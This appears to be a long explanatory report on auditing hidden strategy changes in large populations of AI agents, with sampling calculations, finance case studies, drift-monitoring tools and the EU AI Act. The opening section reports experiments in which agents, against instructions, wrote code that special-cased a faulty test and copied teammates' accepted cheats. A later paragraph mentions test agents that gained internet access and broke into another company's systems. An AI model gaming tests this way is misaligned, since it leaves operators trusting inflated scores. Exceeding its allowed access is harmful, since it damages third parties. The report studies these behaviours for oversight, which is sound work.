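The largest recent experiments concern cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents to report an impossible task and not to write code that treats test inputs as special cases. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the test.

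Seven per cent of agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated without it.

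When agents saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced later cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) who then saw them in the record still cheated.

The effect depended heavily on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

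Vaid also tracked cheating in networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings, but was 12 per cent at the end when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

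The task score rose as cheating spread, because honest solutions normally failed the faulty test. An operator who trusted the test would have thought performance was improving. Someone who knew about the fault could have inferred the amount of cheating almost directly from the pass rate. If the tests had been sound and agents had started cheating only on problems they could already solve, the score might not have changed. Vaid identified cheats by using a program to flag suspicious code, then having language models check it without knowing which condition it came from.

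These agents responded strongly to one another's work, while those on Moltbook hardly responded. One likely reason is that a teammate's cheat gave an agent a working solution to the problem it was working on, whereas a popular post gave an agent no particular reason to change its own posts.

Most of Vaid's experiments compared separate groups of agents that saw different records, so they don't show an individual agent changing its strategy. The results are compatible with a fixed strategy such as "do what the system seems to accept". Tests on a second problem with an empty record give some evidence of whether the behaviour lasts. When the same conversation continued, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and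 32 per cent. In the networks, where the record never labelled a cheat as accepted, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

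## Deciding whether hidden turnover matters

Agents that keep changing their numbers in a guessing game do little harm, but agents that copy a teammate's cheating can ruin the work their operator wanted. An auditor who finds turnover behind a stable group metric therefore has to decide whether anyone needs to act on it. One answer is that no one ever needs to, because an operator should watch only the results.

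### The case for watching only outcomes

The argument against tracking hidden turnover has three premises. First, harm consists of bad outcomes, such as failed jobs or lost money, so a population that keeps producing good outcomes is doing no harm. Second, turnover may show that agents are adapting as they should. Third, following thousands of agents is expensive and can expose their owners' business. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which simulates 512 users with AI assistants, assumes minimal supervision because having people check every decision would be impractical or expensive.

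*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) argues that operators can make a population safer without knowing what its agents are like. Its example is an incident in July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability gained open internet access and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A mean field game is a mathematical model of many small, interchangeable agents, each responding to the group as a whole rather than to particular agents. The paper proves that if one feature of the environment has a certain value, no agent in the model attacks, whatever the agents' rate of discovery, exposure to detection or concern for collective benefit. If such a proof applied to a real system, turnover could not bring the attacks back, but the proof would not cover harms that the model leaves out.

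### Where the premises hold

Turnover does no harm unless it eventually affects an outcome, but an average covers only some outcomes, and only after they have happened. If a new strategy causes a disaster on one day in 1,000, its first 100 days have a 90 per cent chance of passing without one. Watching outcomes works well when mistakes are frequent, small and easy to reverse, as with agents that sort email, but badly when even one failure would be unacceptable.

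Turnover can also be healthy. In the reactor study, the microbial communities whose mix changed more functioned more stably. Youssefmir and Huberman's *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* points out that a population with a fixed mix of strategies may become unstable if payoffs suddenly change. But agents adapt to whatever earns them a reward, which may not be what the operator wants. For example, the agents that learned to cheat were adapting to a faulty test.

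Cost and privacy are good reasons to limit tracking, especially when little is at stake, but an auditor can track only some agents and keep their records private. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of a US futures market and published results only for groups of traders. An auditor could have covered about 34 per cent of that market's trading volume by following just 16 of its more than 15,000 accounts. However, a small harmful group may not be among the largest agents, and a random sample can miss it too. If 50 of 10,000 agents are harmful, a random sample of 500 has about an 8 per cent chance of including none of them.

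### Fifty agents in ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 agents each do one job a day and succeed 97 per cent of the time. Fifty of them then adopt a strategy that succeeds only 77 per cent of the time. They make up 0.5 per cent of the population, so the average falls by 0.1 percentage points (0.005 × 20), to 96.9 per cent.

| | Agents | Expected failures a day before | Expected failures a day after |
|---|---|---|---|
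| Agents that changed strategy | 50 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| All other agents | 9,950 | 298.5 | 298.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 310 |

The number of failures varies by chance from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 17, so ten more failures a day would not stand out. Even an operator who knew that the normal success rate was exactly 97 per cent would need about 12 days of records for the drop to reach two standard errors. If the other agents improved by 0.1 percentage points, the average would not fall. Yet for customers of the 50 agents, failures would be nearly eight times as common as before.

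Individual records show the problem much more clearly. Over 100 jobs, an unchanged agent fails about 3 times and a changed one about 23 times. If the auditor flags every agent with 13 or more failures, they will catch nearly all of the 50 changed agents, with only about a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging even one unchanged agent.

This works only if the same agents keep the bad strategy. If a different 50 agents use it each day, every agent's long-run success rate will be close to 96.9 per cent, so none will stand out. The auditor then has to group jobs by strategy instead. On a typical day, the 50 jobs done with the bad strategy would include 11 or 12 failures. At the normal failure rate, 50 jobs would include that many failures less than once in a million days.

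Whether ten extra failures a day matter depends on the agents' work. They may be tolerable in film suggestions, but not in prescription checks.

### Test results that no longer apply

Turnover can leave an operator relying on tests of a mix of strategies that has since changed. Suppose strategies A and B do equally well in normal conditions, but in a surge of demand 1 per cent of jobs fail under A and 20 per cent under B. If 90 per cent of agents used A during the stress test, 2.9 per cent of jobs would have failed. If only 10 per cent use A now, 18.1 per cent would fail in a surge, although average performance in normal conditions has not changed.

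The operator can update the old result by reweighting it, as in this example, only if each strategy performs the same regardless of what the other agents do. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) shows how much the population can matter. It tested seven populations of language models in the same 228 situations under five alternative rules, for a total of 33,924 games, and found that the safest rule for one population could be the least safe for another. An operator who chose the safest rule in testing and later replaced the models could end up with the least safe one.

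Some conclusions held across populations. One of the five rules was not clearly the safest in any situation or for any population, so an operator could reject it without knowing which models would be playing.

### Strategies that become alike

Agents can also move from many strategies to one, much as the fish communities west of Scotland became more alike. If every strategy earns the same reward, the average stays level, but all the agents now share the weaknesses of the remaining strategy. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, describes a related danger, "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on the same model agree without providing independent checks. Three independent reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of errors will all miss the same error 0.1 per cent of the time, but three identical copies that always make the same mistakes will do so 10 per cent of the time.

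*The Clone Game*, a 2026 paper, proves that a single attack can work against every agent in a population even when total reward is as high as possible and no agent can gain by changing strategy. Suppose two strategies earn the same reward, and each has a flaw that the other lacks. An attack that exploits one strategy's flaw works on every agent if they all use that strategy, but on only half of them if they are split evenly between the two. More generally, the chance that an attack found against one randomly chosen agent also works on another is the sum of the squares of each strategy's share of the population, which is 1 divided by the inverse Simpson index.

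The paper also proposes a learning rule that gives agents a bonus for choosing rare actions. In six simple games, the average success rate of attacks was 47.2 per cent under this rule, down from 61.3 per cent under a standard learning rule, and agents kept 94 per cent of the reward. The improvement and the loss of reward are both modest, and the improvement depends on the paper's assumption that each attack works only on a particular action. If one strategy is much harder to attack than the others, it may be safer for every agent to use it.

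Agents can become or stay alike for several reasons. The simulated users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* imitate more successful peers. *The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, studies games in which agents do better by making different choices. It shows that identical copies of a model that learn together can get stuck in a worse outcome because learning keeps them identical. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity that agents start with from similarity that they develop because it is rewarded. Using models from several companies may reduce the initial similarity, but agents may still converge if they are rewarded for it. The paper also cites evidence that access to generative AI has made cryptocurrency trading more uniform.

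### The hedge fund losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered record losses. Most were "market-neutral", meaning they balanced purchases with bets on falling prices to limit the effect of movements in the whole market. On 7 and 8 August, when the losses were already severe, the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose by 0.62 and 1.44 per cent. It fell by 2.95 per cent on 9 August but ended the week about 1.5 per cent higher.

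Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. From 7 to 9 August it lost 6.85 per cent, or 7.6 standard deviations for a three-day period, based on its daily returns in 2006. It gained 5.92 per cent on 10 August, which reduced its loss for the week to 0.43 per cent. A weekly chart of this strategy would not have shown the crisis, but real funds that had sold shares to limit their losses missed part of the recovery.

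Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because of losses in other markets. Funds using similar methods owned many of the same shares, so these sales reduced the value of their holdings and forced some of them to sell too. Khandani and Lo call this explanation tentative because their evidence is indirect, but it accounts well for both the rapid recovery and the fact that losses were concentrated in similar funds.

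The risk had probably been building for years while returns stayed steady. Between 1998 and 2007, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57 to 0.13 per cent as more money went into similar strategies. According to Khandani and Lo, managers typically borrowed more to keep returns up. To match its 1998 return in 2007, the simulated strategy would have needed positions worth about nine times its capital, compared with two times in 1998. An investor watching only returns would have seen little change, but the same price movement would have caused a loss more than four times as large.

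Past crises gave little warning of the 2007 losses. Khandani and Lo's simulated strategy was hardly affected in August 1998, when Russia's debt default caused huge losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. The finance paper *WARNING* (2010) argues that even a much longer history of share prices would have done little to explain the 2007 losses, because markets change.

Data on which shares were trading might have been more useful. In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) ranked shares on five measures that such funds commonly use. From late July, heavy trading in a share was much more closely related to these rankings, which suggests that funds using the measures had begun to sell before the worst losses. But Khandani and Lo knew what to look for, and an analyst at the time might not have recognised the signal.

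Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48 per cent in October 2026, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87 per cent. These figures don't show whether the funds used similar strategies.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

A group metric can also collapse while important agents keep the same strategy. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A large investor was using a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as trading volume rose. During the disruption, more than 20,000 trades in individual securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes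 earlier.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied traders who bought and sold throughout the day while keeping their holdings small. The researchers classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and about 190 others as market makers. For each group, they estimated how holdings changed from second to second as prices moved. While prices were falling, the high-frequency traders' pattern did not differ significantly from that of the previous three days, but the market makers' did.

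The 16 high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. An auditor who followed only their accounts would probably have found no turnover and might have concluded that the market was safe. Steady strategies therefore do not guarantee a steady total, because an unusually large order can exceed an existing limit. The study measured only one aspect of the traders' behaviour, so some of them may have changed their programs.

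### Wealth that moves between strategies

In markets, a strategy's influence depends on how much money the traders using it have, so the mix of strategies can change even if no trader adopts a new one. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market with one stock and three strategies. Value investors buy the stock when it is cheap relative to its expected dividends, trend followers buy when its price has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell largely at random. Profits and losses change how much money each group has.

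The strategies earn equal returns, about 2 per cent a year, when noise traders have roughly 43 per cent of the wealth, value investors 34 per cent and trend followers 23 per cent. On average, the market moves towards this balance, but chance keeps moving it away. Even after 200 simulated years, the shares of wealth were often more than 20 per cent away from it. One reason is that it is hard to tell which strategy is better. It would take about 400 years to confirm that a strategy's return relative to its risk is 20 per cent better than that of a typical share index.

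Prices are stable across most mixes of the three strategies, but become much more volatile when trend followers hold much of the wealth and value investors hold little. In one 200-year run, the wealth of the three strategies explained 79 per cent of the variation in volatility. Scholl and colleagues suggest that regulators, who can potentially see every participant's balance sheet, could use such information to recognise when a market is in danger. The result is promising, but the model is deliberately simple, and the 79 per cent figure comes from the same run that the researchers used to fit the relationship.

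### Drift that ends in a burst of instability

Youssefmir and Huberman found that agents can also drift into instability by switching strategies. In their model, thousands of agents choose between two resources, such as computer servers, and the payoff from each depends on how many agents use it. One version has three strategies, which use information 0, 3 or 5 time units old. Agents with old information can overreact, as with any delayed feedback.

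Many mixes of these strategies produce the same steady use of the two servers. While use is steady, old information is as good as new, so all three strategies perform equally well and the mix drifts at random. Eventually too many agents depend on old information, and the number using each server starts to swing widely. Up-to-date information then becomes valuable again, agents switch to it, and the swings die down. When agents switched strategies more often, these unstable periods were more frequent but shorter.

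The researchers give an equation for which mixes are stable. A small disturbance grows or shrinks in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and λ satisfies:

λ = −α[1 + g(f₁e^(−λτ₁) + f₂e^(−λτ₂) + …)]

Here α is how often agents reconsider their choice. A share f₁ of agents have information that is τ₁ out of date, a share f₂ have information that is τ₂ out of date, and so on. If use of a server rises by 1 percentage point, the chance that a reconsidering agent picks it falls by *g* points. The mix is stable if every solution for λ has a negative real part.

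If *g* is below 1, every mix is stable. For larger values, the mix is guaranteed to be stable if the share of agents with current information exceeds (1 − 1/*g*)/2. With the payoffs in the simulation, *g* is about 3.4, so this threshold is about 35 per cent. An operator could therefore allow unlimited switching as long as enough agents had current information. Average server use would not show how close the system was to the threshold.

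### Questions for the auditor

These questions help separate harmless turnover from turnover that calls for new tests. If the answer to any of them is in the last column, that is enough reason to test again.

| Question | Turnover is probably harmless if | New tests are needed if |
|---|---|---|
| How bad could the first visible failure be? | It would be small and easy to reverse | It could be severe or permanent, and earlier tests did not cover the new strategies |
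| Do earlier tests cover the current population? | Tests included these strategies in a similar mix | Untested strategies or combinations now do much of the work |
| Could many agents fail for the same reason? | Agents still use varied strategies with different weaknesses | More agents now depend on one strategy, model or source of information |
| Are any groups doing much worse than average? | Results are similar across agents, strategies and customers | A small group has much worse results |
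| Can some mixes make the system unstable? | It stayed stable in tests of every mix it is likely to reach | The mix is moving towards one that was unstable or untested |

The operator should also retest if conditions go beyond those in earlier tests, even if no agent has changed strategy. A market that has handled orders for 4,000 contracts may not handle one for 75,000.

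## Carrying out the audit and reporting the result

Suppose an auditor has to examine 10,000 agents that screen job applications, one for each of 10,000 employers. Developer V supplies 4,000 of them, W 3,000, X 2,000, Y 800 and Z 200. Every agent passes the best fifth of its applications to a human recruiter, so the group metric, the share of applicants who reach a recruiter, stays at 20 per cent whatever criteria the agents use. The auditor wants to know how many agents change how they choose that fifth.

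Before collecting any results, the auditor writes down what will count as a change. In this example, each agent gets one of two labels, "qualifications first" or "experience first". To avoid influencing the live agent, the auditor makes a copy of it, including its memory, and shows the copy 41 pairs of fictional applications. In each pair, one applicant has better qualifications and the other has more experience. The label depends on which kind of applicant the copy prefers more often.

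### Choosing the panel

If 2 per cent of agents have changed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen agents include none of them is 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent when *n* is 149, so a random sample of 149 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one changed agent. An auditor who finds no changes in such a sample has good evidence that fewer than 2 per cent of agents changed, but not that none did.

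The calculation assumes that the test recognises every changed agent. If it recognises only 80 per cent of them, the auditor needs to sample 186 agents rather than 149. The sample must also be random and come from a complete list. Developer Z supplies 200 agents, which is 2 per cent of the total. If all 200 change, a random sample of 149 will include about three of them on average, but a sample from developers who volunteer will miss them all if Z doesn't take part.

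To get a separate result for each developer, the auditor draws 149 agents from each, or 745 in total. The auditor doesn't tell the developers which agents are in the panel, so they can't give those agents special treatment.

### Setting the baseline

The auditor labels the whole panel of 745 agents twice on the same day, using identical copies. Fifteen (2 per cent) get a different label the second time, although none has changed. At that rate, a sample of 149 would contain about three false changes, so finding at least one changed label would not show that any agent had changed.

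One remedy is to test each agent three times and use the majority label. If errors are independent, a 2 per cent disagreement rate means each test is wrong about 1 per cent of the time. At least two of the three tests are then wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, which reduces the expected number of false changes in the panel between two dates from 15 to about 0.5.

This doesn't help with an agent that weighs qualifications and experience almost equally, because its majority label will also keep flipping. The auditor should look for such agents in the baseline tests and give them a third label, "no clear preference".

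### Setting the interval

In the first month, about 37 of the 745 agents (5 per cent) change each week. If every agent has the same chance of changing each week, independently of the others, 0.95¹³, or 51 per cent, will never have changed after 13 weeks. A certificate issued at the start of the quarter will then describe only about half the agents by the end. To keep that share at 90 per cent, the auditor would have to retest every two weeks.

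The share of agents that stay unchanged depends on whether some agents change more often than others. If 500 agents change each week, 95 per cent of the population will still be unchanged after 13 weeks if they are always the same 500, but only 35 per cent will be if each week's 500 have not changed before. The panel shows which is happening.

The auditor decides to continue testing weekly. If there are two labels and each agent has a 5 per cent chance of switching each week, about 49 per cent of agents would switch at least once during the quarter. Tests only at the beginning and end would detect a change in about 37 per cent, because some agents would have switched back.

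### When one update changes many agents

Both calculations fail if agents change together. Suppose that only V's agents change, and only when V updates their underlying model. There is a 5 per cent chance of an update each week, and an update changes all 4,000 agents. On average, 2 per cent of the population still changes each week (5 per cent of 40 per cent). But in 19 weeks out of 20 no agent changes, so a sample of any size will find none. In the other week, about 60 agents in a random sample of 149 will have changed. The chance of finding a changed agent in any week is therefore about 5 per cent, not 95 per cent.

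Each of V's agents still has a 51 per cent chance of remaining unchanged for 13 weeks. But the certificate will describe either all of V's agents or none of them, and it could become outdated the day after the auditor issues it.

The auditor therefore needs to retest on a schedule and also after events that can alter an agent's behaviour. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists several, including model updates, new instructions, safety patches, new tools and a change in the people or systems the agent deals with. The auditor asks developers to report these events, and also retests if conditions move outside the range covered by earlier tests.

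Some updates will go unreported. To catch them, the auditor can test eight agents from each developer every day, and retest that developer's whole panel if two or more of the eight change on the same day. If an update changes half of a developer's agents, this rule has only about a 4 per cent chance of missing it. When agents change at the ordinary rate of 5 per cent a week, the rule would cause less than one unnecessary retest a quarter on average.

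### Proposed tools for detecting drift

Several researchers have proposed software to monitor agents for "drift", which usually means a gradual change in behaviour. The field is still small. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that only 14 were mainly about whether results stay valid over time.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures of a team of agents into an "Agent Stability Index", where 1 means perfectly stable. The index compares the team's recent behaviour with its first 20 interactions, and drift is signalled if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The task success rate was 50.6 per cent in drifting systems and 87.3 per cent in stable ones.

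All of these results come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents. This is easy to miss because the paper's limitations section mentions observation windows of up to 18 months and data from financial services. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call the paper an "empirical study" and cite it as demonstrating that this kind of degradation is measurable. But the results depend on the assumptions Rath built into the simulation, so an auditor cannot use them to estimate how often real agents drift. The results are also partly circular, because human corrections lower the index and are then reported as a consequence of drift.

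Averaging 12 measures can also hide a large change in a few of them. The three measures of tool use make up a quarter of the index. If their scores fall from 0.95 to 0.35 while the others stay at 0.95, the index falls only to 0.80, which does not trigger an alarm.

Three of Rath's measures track joint behaviour: how often agents agree, how many messages they need to hand over a task, and how closely each agent keeps to its own type of task. The last is the mutual information between agents and tasks, which is high if knowing the agent makes it easy to guess the task. This measure will not detect two specialists swapping jobs completely, because its value will be the same before and after the swap.

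Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, describe a system that records which agents depend on the output of others. If one agent fails a check, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. It also compares each agent's written reasoning with samples from when it was approved, and watches for new versions of the underlying model. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested it only in a simulation of 17 agents, where it responded to one agent's failure by blocking the six agents that depended on that agent and no others. The simulation also showed that baselines need care, because a common way of setting the alarm threshold flagged about 90 per cent of the unchanged agents in the highest-risk group. In the recruitment example, V's 4,000 agents don't use one another's output, so the record of dependencies would not link them. The version check could catch an update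 to their shared model, but only if the provider gave it a new version number.

Two other proposals deal with joint behaviour but would not measure turnover across a large population. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes the CHANGE framework, in which agents would share summaries of their reasoning so that the system can detect conflicts and get them to agree on a policy. The paper illustrates this with two imaginary customer-support agents but reports no experiment, and a common policy could also make agents more likely to fail in the same way. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) examines how rules weaken as agents pass work to one another. For example, a ban on deleting files outside one part of a program might become an instruction to clean up irrelevant files.

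Other tools follow agents one at a time:

- *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) compares how each model in a group answers questions with known answers in two periods. Its developers measured a baseline difference of 0.033 between samples with no change. The difference rose to 0.074 when a fifth of the later data came from after a change in behaviour, but was only 0.036 when a tenth did. A recent change can therefore go unnoticed.
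- *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) checks each step of a programming agent's work before the agent carries it out. It uses fixed algorithms rather than a language model as judge. It looks for drift within one task, not over months.
- *Nautilus Compass* (2026) scores how closely each user's prompt resembles examples of good and bad behaviour. Because the score depends on the prompt, an agent that starts responding differently to the same prompt will get the same score as before.

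An auditor could use some of these tools to decide when to retest. None of them estimates how many agents across several developers have changed strategy, so the auditor still needs the panel.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classes the screening of job applications as high-risk, so its rules on "post-market monitoring" are relevant to the example. Article 72 requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act, according to Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024). The definition of post-market monitoring in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* covers the systems that providers themselves put on the market or into service.

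V and W must therefore each monitor their own agents, but Article 72 doesn't require anyone to combine the results. It does require the monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems. That would probably cover agents that respond to one another, but it is less clear that it covers agents that work separately and all change at once.

The other provision concerns "substantial modification". A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Under Article 3(23), as quoted by Nannini and colleagues, a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. Recital 128, in the copy published by DATUREX (2024),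 says that changes from continued learning should not count if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them.

Suppose each developer has assessed both ways of ranking applicants and found that both comply. Half the agents could then switch from ranking experience first to ranking qualifications first without any substantial modification. An applicant with long experience but no degree might suddenly do worse with thousands of employers.

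Nannini and colleagues argue that the law is better suited to separate software updates than to gradual changes in behaviour. They recommend keeping dated records of each agent's tools, memory and permissions, and setting a threshold of change that triggers reassessment. In April 2026 they wrote that providers could not legally market high-risk agents whose drift they could not trace, because the Act's requirements were "already binding". Those requirements were not yet binding, and lawmakers have since postponed them.

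The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new timetable:

| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
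| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Article 72 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the regulation postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Most systems already on the market when the requirements begin will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An older agent whose behaviour shifts while its design stays the same might therefore remain exempt.

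Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026, reports that the standard on quality management has been published and the other standards for high-risk systems are still in development.

### Writing the finding

After 13 weeks, the auditor has these results:

| Developer | Agents | In panel | Changed at least once | Left with no change seen |
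|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 4,000 | 149 | 79 | 10 |
| W | 3,000 | 149 | 67 | 10 |
| X | 2,000 | 149 | 75 | 0 |
| Y | 800 | 149 | 60 | 0 |
| Z | 200 | 149 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 745 | 311 | 20 |

In the panel, 311 of 745 agents changed, or 42 per cent. But this gives Z's agents as much weight as V's, although V has 20 times as many. Weighting each developer's result by its share of the population gives 48 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4 points either way. If all 20 agents that left had also changed, the estimate would be 53 per cent. The auditor could write:

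> From 31 August to 30 November 2026, the agents passed 20 per cent of applicants to recruiters every week, as their instructions require. In that period, an estimated 48 per cent of the 10,000 agents switched at least once between putting qualifications first and putting experience first. The estimate comes from weekly tests of 745 randomly chosen agents. Allowing for sampling error and for 20 agents that left, the true figure is probably between 44 and 57 per cent. Labelling errors probably account for less than 1 percentage point. We did not investigate why the agents switched, whether the switches harmed applicants, or how the agents weigh other factors. The finding does not cover agents that arrived after 31 August or switches after 30 November.

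The first sentence can explain why the metric is steady only because the agents' instructions fix it at 20 per cent. In most audits, the auditor would need separate tests to explain a steady metric, and without them should say that the cause is unknown.

If the auditor had tested only 149 agents from the whole population and found no changes, "the agents are stable" would claim too much. A better version would be:

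> We found no changes among 149 randomly chosen agents. If 2 per cent of all agents had changed, a sample of this size would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

### Common errors

A reader can often spot mistakes in an audit without access to the data:

| Error | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Inferring that agents are stable because the total is | The only evidence is a chart of the group metric |
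| Treating "no changes found" as "no changes" | The report doesn't give the sample size or the smallest change the test could reliably detect |
| Counting labelling errors as changes | There are no repeat tests of unchanged agents, or the same few agents keep switching back and forth |
| Choosing labels to suit the result | The report gives no date for the definitions, or they differ from those in the audit plan |
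| Ignoring agents that left | The number of agents falls between dates without explanation |
| Giving small developers too much weight | The panel has equal numbers from each developer, and the headline figure is a simple average |
| Confusing "different at the end" with "changed at least once" | The auditor tested on only two dates but reports how many agents ever changed |
| Assuming that agents change independently | Most changes happened on a few dates or at one developer, but the report projects a constant weekly rate |
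| Relying on a certificate for too long | The certificate has an expiry date but doesn't list events that would end it sooner |
| Presenting simulated results as observations | The methods section describes simulated agents, while the conclusions refer to deployed ones |
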